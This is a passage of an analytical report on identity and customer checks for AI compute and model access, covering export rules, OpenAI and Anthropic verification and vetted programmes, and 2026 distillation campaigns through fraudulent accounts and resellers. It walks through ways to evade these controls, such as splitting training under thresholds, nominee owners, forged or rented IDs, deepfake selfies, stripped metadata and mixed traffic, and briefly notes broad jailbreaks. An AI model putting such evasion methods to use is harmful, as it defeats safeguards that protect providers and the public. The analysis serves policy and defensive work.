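| | Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Commerce's proposal (2024) | BIS's rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Anyone above the threshold | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country |
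| Threshold | Total calculations, with a number for the government to set and revise | None for identity checks | 12 million TPP of capacity |
| Providers covered | American providers first, others by agreement | American providers and their foreign resellers | Overseas data centres with the controlled chips |
| What the government receives | Reports on high-risk customers | Yearly certificates and reports on training of large AI models | Licence applications |

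### What a provider can see

Providers generally promise not to look at their customers' data, and companies would be reluctant to put trade secrets on rented machines if providers looked. Even without looking, a provider has the account's contact and payment details, the internet addresses that the customer's staff log in from, the number and type of chips rented, and the hours of use. It can usually also measure how heavily the chips are used and how much traffic passes between them.

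Heim and his co-authors argue in the 2024 paper that such information is often enough to tell how much compute a job has used and whether it is training a model or running one. Training a large model keeps many chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside world. Running a finished model for the public produces a stream of requests and answers that rises during the day and falls at night. A customer could disguise training by adding false traffic or idling some chips, but would pay for chips doing no useful work.

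The provider can't see what the model is for, what data the customer trained it on, or what the customer is doing on another provider's machines. It also can't tell who gives the instructions if the customer's staff log in through a proxy. If the customer is a reseller, the provider sees one large customer and may see none of the people using the chips.

These limits will matter when operators apply the exemption for recommender systems. A social media company trains its recommender on the same chips it could use for a language model, and an operator that relies on the exemption has to know which one the company is training. Traffic may help, since a live recommender has to respond to users constantly. But the operator will probably rely mostly on the customer's written assurance, and a large company with a real recommender could run something else alongside it.

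### A worked case

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips for roughly two months, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. The chips had the same processing speed as the H200, so the cluster totalled about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model of that size. It sets up a Malaysian subsidiary, and the subsidiary buys compute from a reseller in Singapore, which rents it from three data centres in different countries with different owners.

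The Malaysian address does not help the Chinese company, because the rule is based on the ultimate parent. If the Chinese company appears on the subsidiary's share register, a competent search will find it. The company can avoid this by paying a local businessman to hold the shares, so that the register lists him instead. BIS's concern with indirect control is meant to cover such arrangements, but an outsider would find little evidence of control exercised through phone calls and a private contract. Setting up the subsidiary would not be hard either, given how many corporate service providers offered anonymous companies in the shell-company experiment.

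Selling through a reseller does not remove the legal duty, because the rule covers indirect access. But each data centre knows only the reseller and has to ask it who the final users are. The reseller earns money from these customers and may not want to know. According to Stan, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. A data centre could insist on the right to audit the reseller's records, but they will contain a false name if the reseller was fooled or is lying.

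The company then splits the work across three data centres with 683 chips each. Each site provides about 10.8 million TPP, which is under the limit. The sites belong to different companies, and their operators know of no connection between them, so it would be hard to treat them as linked. None of the three operators needs a licence, even if all of them know that the customer is Chinese.

Splitting a training run between countries slows it down, because chips training one model together have to exchange results constantly, and links between countries are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Methods that exchange results less often reduce the problem but lose some efficiency. Much other work, including running a finished model, generating training data and trying out many small experiments, doesn't need these links and can be done nearly as well at three sites as at one.

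The company may not even need three. If it rented 757 chips at a single data centre, just under the limit, it could use the same 2.8 million chip-hours in about five months, so the rule would have delayed a model of that size by three months. The rule would hinder a much larger project far more, and the newest models take far more compute than DeepSeek-V3 did, so the threshold still protects a lead in the most advanced models.

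Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered this case only if the government had set a low enough threshold, as 2.8 million chip-hours on these chips is at most about 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 order. Even then, each provider would have seen only a third of the total. Egan and Heim recognised this problem and wanted providers to work with one another and with the government to prevent evasion. If one of the sellers was American, Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required a name, a payment source and login addresses for the foreign subsidiary, however little it rented. The nominee owner would have passed that check too, but investigators who later became suspicious could have noticed that accounts at several providers shared a bank account or a login address.

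To catch a customer while they are splitting work across providers, someone would have to compare the providers' accounts. Three accounts that open in the same week, use the same kind of chip and go idle at the same time are easy to connect for anyone who can see all three. At present nobody can, unless the providers share their records or send them to an agency. Even then, the comparison depends on the customer carelessly reusing some detail.

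### Industry's objections and the replies

Not all cloud companies oppose identity checks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for rules inspired by KYC before Egan and Heim published their paper. Most objections concern who would pay for the checks, how customers' secrets would be handled, and whether customers would switch to other providers.

The cost of checking customers depends almost entirely on the size of customer the rule covers. Renting 760 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour costs about $13 million, so a provider could spend $10,000 investigating who owns such a customer and use less than 0.1% of the revenue. The same investigation would make no sense for a student renting a server at $5 a month, where even a one-dollar automated check would take a fifth of the first month's revenue. The complaint about cost is therefore much stronger against the 2024 proposal than against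 a rule with a high threshold. A threshold still leaves some costs, because an operator has to know whether its Chinese customers add up to 12 million TPP across linked sites, and that requires at least basic ownership information on customers well below the limit.

Confidentiality is harder to settle. Egan and Heim maintain that their approach needs no sacrifice of privacy, because providers already know how much compute each customer uses. That is true of usage figures, but less so of the names of a private company's owners or a report to a government that a particular company has begun an unusually large training run. Several of the biggest cloud companies also develop AI, so a customer may worry that a rival will learn its plans. If providers pooled records to catch workloads split among them, they would be sharing customer information with direct competitors, and perhaps breaking competition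 law. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on what antitrust law allows. It might be simpler for each provider to report to an agency that does the matching itself, though customers would then have to trust the agency.

The November rule threatens business, at least in the short term. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in roughly the first two weeks after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's work. Some of that business may return once BIS grants licences, and the figure doesn't separate deals that the rule was meant to stop from those that nervous operators abandoned unnecessarily.

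BIS can partly answer the argument that customers will move to foreign clouds. Its rule applies to the chips wherever they are, so a Norwegian or Brazilian data centre that uses American technology faces the same restriction as an American provider's overseas data centre. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. American providers lose few customers to foreign competitors that obey the rule, though they may lose many to those that don't.

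Chinese developers may instead stop renting abroad and train at home. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis considers this likely, with overseas data centres used more for running the finished models. The developers would train on both Chinese and American chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. A developer using them has no foreign provider that could check its identity or cut off its access.

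## Model APIs: who is asked for identification and for what

Most people use AI through an account with the company that made the model, rather than by renting chips. They type into its chatbot or write software that sends requests through its application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. A company that runs its own model can normally read these requests, whereas compute providers generally promise not to read what their customers do. It can therefore judge customers partly by their requests, and needs identification mainly when those aren't enough. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic have both published detailed rules about when they ask for identification.

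### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI began checking organisations that use its API. A developer who wanted the newest models had to present a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it was responding to "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its rules, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

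Under the 90-day rule, someone who rented out a passport could rent it out again every three months. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now lets a person verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. The change also affects honest people, such as a consultant who manages accounts for three small firms and can personally verify only one of them. Developers complained about this kind of limit in a 2025 forum thread, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, when the rule was looser.

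The check has also spread beyond the API. OpenAI may require it before a customer uses particular products, features, models or programmes. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* adds that the company occasionally asks ordinary users for identification and makes no exceptions. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a request may similarly appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during a routine integrity check, or for other safety and legal reasons.

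| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An individual supplies | Physical government photo ID, and a selfie if requested | The same |
| An organisation supplies | Legal name and address; registration or tax number, business documents and proof of authority if requested | Legal name, address and registration number, plus the applicant's own ID |
| Documents refused | Copies, screenshots, mobile and digital IDs | The same |
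| Limit per person | One account or organisation | None stated |
| Who holds the images | Not stated on its verification page | Persona, an identity-checking company |
| After a failure | Another try only if the process offers one; existing access continues | Several tries, then a help form |
| Appeal | Only if the process offers one; no manual override | Staff review through the help form; a separate appeal form for banned accounts |

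Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images and how Persona may use them. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic does not store copies. OpenAI also works with Persona, which has screened new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, though this works only on people who sign up under their real names.

Both companies refuse mobile driving licences, although a digitally signed licence is much harder to forge than a plastic card. Neither gives a reason, but it may be that they check pictures. A signature protects a licence only if the checker's software reads it, and a real mobile licence looks the same as a good imitation in a photograph of a phone screen.

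The business checks are narrower than a bank's. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records, which should expose an invented company. But neither API provider lists beneficial owners among the details it requires. A shell company with a genuine registration number and a director willing to show their own passport might pass both providers' checks.

Verifying an organisation doesn't identify everyone who uses its account, as Gartner analyst Avivah Litan pointed out about the original check in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025). One person shows a passport, and then employees, contractors and customers of whatever the organisation builds can all send requests through its account. The check tells the model developer who is responsible for the account, but not who sent a particular request.

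### Grades of access

Someone with an ordinary account may never have to show identification. Some products and models require verification, but a customer who fails OpenAI's check can keep using what they already had access to. Vetted programmes, mostly for cybersecurity and biology, also require applicants to explain why they need access.

Customers who move up a grade often get the same model with fewer refusals. A criminal and someone testing their employer's defences may send identical requests for code that exploits a software flaw. The developer can refuse both, help both, or find out who is asking.

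Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company reorganised on 6 October 2026, has three tiers. The second is for red teams, which look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming software flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
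| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

Anthropic does not require any of this for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws. Even the highest tier excludes extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, and no tier loosens the safeguards on biology.

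OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a similar structure. Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work, reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for cybersecurity and is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions for individuals. OpenAI relaxes the standard safeguards on its most capable general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red customers.

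Google also has a vetted programme, but it does not appear to publish a comparable identity procedure for ordinary Gemini API customers. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to advanced models to "high-priority defenders" such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* also lists Google Cloud customers and cybersecurity partners.

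### How OpenAI admits a security researcher

An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI requires applicants to secure their accounts before it looks at their identification. They must register at least two ways of signing in, including a physical security key, a small device holding a secret code that nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI then turns off the account's password and any sign-in codes sent by email or text message.

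Persona then checks the applicant's government ID, runs KYC checks and reviews other signals such as the state of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The applicant then chooses which security key to use for Daybreak, and OpenAI decides whether to approve them. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the risks, so it may still refuse an applicant who completes every step. After approval, the standard safeguards stay on until the user turns Daybreak on.

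The security key ties later sign-ins to the person who passed the check. IT Brew quoted Litan in 2025 as warning that criminals would hijack a verified user's login, and a key they can't copy makes this much harder. The key does less to prevent people from renting out their identities, because a willing lender can mail it to somebody else or sign in and hand over the computer. OpenAI withdraws access from anyone who removes the key from their account, and they must repeat the identity check to regain it.

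### When an institution vouches for its users

Organisations have to prove more about themselves and take responsibility for their own staff. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show Anthropic a recognised testing accreditation, membership of an international body for incident responders, or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm that has none of these must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in an independent register, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

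These requirements are harder to fake than a passport photograph, because a fraudster would have to get several independent bodies to vouch for the firm. The year-old registration is the weakest, because a shell company ages without any effort, as a synthetic borrower's credit file does. A credit for finding a flaw shows skill but not good intentions.

Applicants must also attest that they use background checks, company-controlled devices and strong sign-in methods. An attestation is only a promise, but Anthropic's software enforces some of the conditions. For example, if too many people in an organisation on the developer platform have Red Team Access, all of its workspaces lose that access until the number falls.

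In biology, OpenAI puts still more responsibility on the institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms also cover reporting channels for misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The institution must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if somebody misuses the access, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. This gives OpenAI an accountable institution that has money and a reputation to lose and can discipline the person responsible. How well this works depends on whether the institution can monitor what its researchers type.

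OpenAI requires a further approval step for its specialised biology models. According to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a verified member of an organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator then accepts the terms. Only approved users get access, so a university email address is not enough. American university labs without an institutional contract apply through the head of the lab. Anthropic uses a similar method for its discounted science plan, where a verified lab head can add the lab's researchers.

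Vetting an institution achieves little if the institution can resell its access. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into products for outsiders. Anthropic lets approved firms use their access in work for clients, but it must approve each service separately, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves. Customers who use Claude through another company's platform can also apply, but they verify themselves in Anthropic's own portal, so Anthropic does not have to trust the platform's checks.

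Ordinary access bought through a platform has no such safeguard, and the developer mostly relies on what the platform does. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, defines a business customer's authorised users in its enterprise terms as the customer's employees, consultants and contractors. This limits who is allowed to use the account but doesn't establish who actually uses it.

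### Refusals and delays

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applicants it refuses, so outsiders can't calculate a false reject rate. Anthropic acknowledged on an earlier version of its cyber programme page that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Applicants it refuses can reapply after seven days.

OpenAI has revoked some Daybreak Blue approvals because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told those affected to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. When an individual fails verification and remains ineligible, support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

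OpenAI and Anthropic can reach different decisions about the same person. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company said that Anthropic approved them instantly. OpenAI refused their application, which was for personal research, even though the Persona check had succeeded. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't share, but it shows how little a refused applicant can learn about what went wrong.

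### Why identify users at all

In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI to use the check to block malicious developers, enforce limits on use, protect its models from copying, and identify the people behind harmful requests that got past its safeguards. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe compared the check to the KYC rules for cryptocurrency.

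The most practical benefit of identity checks may be that bans last longer. Someone banned from an unverified account can open another with a new email address. If each account needs a new identity, and each identity that passes costs $100, as in the earlier example of forged selfies, an operator banned every week pays $5,200 a year. That might put a small scammer out of business but would barely affect a rival developer copying a model.

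Identification may also discourage people who worry about being traced, though probably not those who use a stolen or rented identity. Neither company seems to have published evidence that misuse fell after it introduced checks.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it shut off both models for everybody because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

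The identity checks developers now use would not have solved this problem even if everyone had passed one, because both companies accept driving licences, and an ordinary American licence does not show citizenship. A developer that expects such orders would have to collect passports or something equivalent, and would then hold more sensitive information about millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

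### Objections and replies

A verified person can still misuse a model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company expects its checks to reduce the risk of misuse in combination with its other safeguards, but not to stop all misuse. Vetted programmes loosen other safeguards for verified users, so a criminal who gets a vetted account has a more useful tool than one with a free account. Developers therefore need to watch vetted accounts more closely than ordinary ones. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though organisations with an exemption can avoid this for internal work.

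Much of the harm may come from people whom nobody has verified. IT Brew notes that OpenAI's research on misuse described surveillance work and romance scams, and a scammer doesn't need a vetted account to write affectionate messages. Checking everyone would be expensive and would shut out many honest people. OpenAI had about 800 million users in April 2025. If each check cost $1 and 3% of genuine users were wrongly refused, checking them all would have cost $800 million and turned away about 24 million people. At the 15% refusal rate typical of the commercial products in the General Services Administration study, it would have turned away 120 million. It seems more sensible to monitor for scams, which need many messages and so leave more evidence, and to save identity checks for abilities that could do serious damage in one use.

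This assumes that the safeguards on unverified accounts hold. Anyone who finds a way around them (a "jailbreak") can get the restricted help without applying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that perfect resistance is probably impossible today and that somebody will probably find a jailbreak that works very broadly. The company tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to find and stop jailbreaks.

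Identity checks do not help with open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. There is no account to verify or close, and only the person running the model receives the requests. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A compute provider might identify some of them, but running a model takes much less hardware than training one. DeepSeek-V3 fits on a single server with eight H200 chips, about 1% of the capacity at which the American rule of November 2026 begins to apply.

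A criminal refused by OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore use an open-weight model instead. The checks still matter if closed models can do something dangerous that open ones can't. Google, promoting its own programme, argues that smaller open-weight models may struggle to fix complicated software flaws, and they would presumably struggle to exploit them too. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, checks on the closed model lose most of their value against misuse, though they may still help to stop competitors copying it. Until then, defenders with vetted access have time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, though slow approvals use up some of that time.

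## Account networks and resold access to AI models

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that wants to distil Claude needs a great many of its answers. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused any company more than 50% owned by firms headquartered there, so a Chinese developer has to use accounts that hide its identity. The campaigns reported in 2026 are the best-documented test of whether account checks can stop a determined customer with plenty of money.

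### The campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the requests to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, but some of DeepSeek's were unusually useful for training. For example, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer and to grade other answers against a set of criteria.

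Anthropic reported a larger campaign in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, attributing it to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen (Euronext, 2026). The operators exchanged 28.8 million messages with Claude through roughly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs over about eight months, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

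The Alibaba accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or about 26 a day. A programmer could send that many requests in a morning. Some accounts were probably much busier than others, but a network this large can operate without any single account looking unusual.

In February Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. In April it began asking selected users for a photo ID and a selfie. The Alibaba campaign began that same month and was larger than the three earlier ones combined. The new checks may have limited its size, but 25,000 accounts still got past them.

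Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment on the letter. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is a common technique. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but its complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service, which Tian's point does not address.

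Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on China, so it has an interest in the accusations, but it did explain how it attributed the February campaigns. It said that metadata (technical information that accompanies each request) matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also said that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

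### Who buys resold access, and why it is cheap

The February campaigns ran through commercial resellers, the "transfer stations" described earlier. Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House both misread this market by treating the proxies as something a few AI labs designed for copying models. Most of the customers she describes are professors, students, programmers, small companies and hobbyists who want a better model than they can get legally. They change one setting so that their software sends requests to the reseller's server, and they pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

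The business operates fairly openly. In one ordinary office building in Beijing, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Few sellers run the whole operation. Some register accounts in bulk, some supply foreign phone numbers or payment cards, and others pool hundreds of accounts for a transfer station to use. When Anthropic bans one account, the pool switches to another, and the customer may not notice.

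Resellers charge far less than AI developers do. Developers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and Qian found resellers commonly charging one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 resellers and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $60. Lenhard works on preventing this kind of fraud, but the prices come from the market's own comparison sites.

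Chinese developers explain the prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning the seller profits from each customer in three ways. The first is by getting access cheaply. Resellers collect Anthropic's $5 free credit on thousands of new accounts, abuse educational discounts, and split a $200 monthly subscription among several people. Some pay with stolen cards or dispute the charges afterwards.

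Resellers can also cheat customers by sending their requests to a cheaper model and labeling the answers as Claude's. Qian cites a study by the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany that audited 17 proxies. Through one of them, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while Google's official service scored about 84%.

The third is selling the logs. The reseller's server handles every request and answer, including long sessions in which programmers work on real software and correct the model's mistakes. These sessions are good training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the logs bring in the real profit, though she could not establish how many resellers sell them or to whom.

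If the logs reach AI labs, a lab could distil Claude without an account of its own. The requests would come from real programmers working on their own problems, so there would be no repetitive prompts for Anthropic to notice. Anthropic could catch the reseller but would have little chance of finding the lab.

### How resellers get past identity checks

Many of their accounts probably never go through a document check, because Anthropic's ordinary sign-up needs only a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address, all of which are sold on the market. Qian reports that she uses Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore and has not had to identify herself.

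When a check does come, suppliers can forge the documents and use deepfake video for the selfie, or have the people recruited in Africa and Latin America complete the check themselves. Qian's evidence for the recruitment is informal conversations and desk research, which can't show how many accounts come from it. There is a precedent, though, in Cambodia and Kenya, where dealers collected people's iris scans for Worldcoin accounts and sold them for under $30. Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project that uses the scans to confirm that each user is a different human.

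A recruit's identity, like any rented one, passes the check because everything checked is genuine, but someone else can control the account an hour later. Employers have the same problem when paid helpers appear in job interviews for someone else.

A limit on accounts per person helps more. Under OpenAI's rule of one verified account or organisation per person, 25,000 verified accounts would need 25,000 different people. At $30 a person, that would cost $750,000 and take a good deal of organising. The limit only works if every account has to be verified.

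Resellers also get access in ways that checks on Anthropic's own customers would not catch. Lenhard found that account pools include logins to coding tools that other companies have built on Claude and similar models. For these tools, Anthropic's customer is the toolmaker, which may have passed every check. Some resellers send requests through customer-support chatbots that will answer any question and may not require an account.

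The recruits also take a risk beyond the AI account. Qian points out that someone could later use the same images to open bank accounts or support a false employment record. The police would then find the recruit rather than the reseller.

### Linking accounts by behaviour

Since documents don't show who controls an account, providers look for signs that one person or organisation controls many accounts. Two accounts that share a payment card are probably related. If they also send requests at matching times and use the same unusual software settings, the similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence. A provider can link every pair of accounts with enough in common and then investigate the whole group, without knowing anyone's name.

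Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts through their shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was spreading requests among them so that no account reached its limit. Prompts can also connect accounts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of slight variations on it are probably collecting training data.

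The economics of resale produce several other signs. According to CyberInsider, US security agencies recommend watching for patterns such as activity around the clock, one account used from many internet addresses, company-sized traffic from a consumer subscription, and new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately. An ordinary customer usually takes a while to find uses for a new subscription, but a reseller has customers waiting and expects to lose the account soon, so it uses the account as fast as it can. It could hide this by starting slowly, but it would get less out of each account before the ban.

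Linking accounts also makes bans more effective. The largest network Anthropic described in February had 20,000 accounts, and banning one account in a network that size barely affects the operator. Just Security reports that replacements appeared within hours. If one account leads the provider to 5,000 others and it bans them all, the operator loses a quarter of its accounts at once and may have to change its payment cards and software.

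Operators have adapted to avoid detection. The same network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so that no account looked dedicated to copying. Some operators now strip the metadata automatically, which would remove the kind of evidence that led Anthropic to Moonshot's staff. Others spread requests across several cloud companies and AI providers, each of which sees only part of the traffic. US agencies say the Chinese developer StepFun pooled its employees' accounts.

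Honest customers can also look like part of an account network. A university's students may share an internet address, a consultancy may pay for fifty subscriptions with one card, and a software company may run automated jobs overnight. Providers therefore need several kinds of evidence before they act, but each additional requirement makes it easier for operators to avoid detection.

### The September advisory and altered answers

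On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and described this as the core of how the companies develop their models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far.

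The advisory says the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that the advisory gives no direct evidence of state involvement. Some of its details, such as MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's February post, so it is not wholly independent confirmation, though it covers more providers than Anthropic could observe. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

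The agencies want providers to detect suspicious activity, share information with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A provider might send a suspect's requests to a weaker model, give shorter reasoning, or vary the style of the answers. The provider would not tell the customer, because a distiller who knew would move to another account, but the agencies do want providers to tell legitimate safety researchers about such changes.

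The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to find out. This is a serious problem because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 run by distillers and resellers. A detector that catches 90% of the bad accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones would flag 22,500 bad accounts and 50,000 honest ones. More than two thirds of the accounts receiving worse answers would be honest.

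Requiring a second sign would cut the number to 500 if only 1% of those 50,000 also showed it, but the signs tend to occur together. A small software firm that runs jobs all night is also likely to reach its limits quickly and to pay for several accounts with one card. The heaviest legitimate users, who pay the most, would be the most likely to suffer.

Banks also keep their suspicions secret when they report a customer to the government, but the report itself does not make the customer's account work worse. Someone who fails an identity check knows something went wrong and can try to appeal. But if an AI provider secretly alters the answers it gives a customer, the customer might spend weeks blaming their own software.

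The measure may also work poorly against its main targets. The agencies say some distillers already run quality checks to detect degraded answers. A large lab can send the same question through several accounts and compare the results, which a freelance programmer with one account can't do. Altered answers are easier to defend when the provider has strong evidence, and CyberInsider reports that the agencies intend them for "high-confidence" cases. But a provider with such evidence could often just ban the accounts, though a ban would alert the operator and altered answers might waste some of the operator's time.

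Sharing information would help connect accounts spread across several providers. SecureWorld points out that the advisory does not specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. The companies compete with one another, so they face the same difficulty as the compute providers that Egan and Heim wanted to work together.

### What price would deter a distiller

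In the earlier example of forged selfies, a verified account cost $100. If each of the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign had cost that much, the total would have been $2.5 million, or about nine cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a 4,000-token answer costs ten cents, so the accounts would nearly double its cost. A company of Alibaba's size could easily afford the increase.

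The $100 figure is probably too high for the accounts resellers use now. If an account provides $2,000 worth of tokens before Anthropic bans it, a reseller selling them at a 97% discount earns $60, and would lose money if the account had cost $100. Resellers who sell this cheaply must be paying much less for accounts, getting far more out of each one, or making their money from logs and swapped models.

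A strict check on every account would therefore hurt the cheap resale market before it hurt the labs. A student who pays a few dollars a month might give up if the price rose tenfold. A lab would compare the higher price with the cost of getting training data another way, such as paying people to write it.

Suppose a worked example written by a person costs $5, which is cheap for skilled work. Each account would have to cost the amounts below for identity costs alone to make distillation as expensive per example.

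| Exchanges before a ban | If every exchange is useful for training | If one in ten is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | $5,750 | $575 |
| 100 | $500 | $50 |
| 20 | $100 | $10 |

At the Alibaba campaign's average number of exchanges per account, an account would have to cost between $575 and $5,750 to deter distillation. An identity check is unlikely to raise the price that far when dealers can buy a poor person's iris scan for under $30. If providers banned accounts after 100 exchanges, a price of $100 might be enough, at least for a distiller who can use only one answer in ten. The operator would also need 288,000 accounts to run a campaign of the same size, and would find it harder to keep so many from sharing a card, an address or a pattern of use.

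Faster detection raises the distiller's costs as effectively as a more expensive identity check does, and the two effects multiply. Banning accounts after a tenth as many exchanges raises the cost per exchange as much as making each account ten times more expensive. But a provider that bans accounts after 100 exchanges has much less evidence about each one, so it will ban more honest customers by mistake.

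Governments could also punish the companies that benefit. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects resellers to get around any restriction short of an outright ban on access because the business is so lucrative. He thinks action against particular companies is more promising. Anthropic pointed out in its letter that Alibaba does business in the United States and that its shares trade in New York, so American authorities have some power over it even if they never find the people who ran the accounts.

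The US government has been reluctant to use that power. Reuters reported in mid-June that the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls do not cover large-scale distillation. A penalty would also need good evidence that a particular company was behind the accounts, and a company can fairly easily avoid leaving such evidence by buying answers or logs from a reseller.

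## Remote hires: how impostors get jobs and what employers can check

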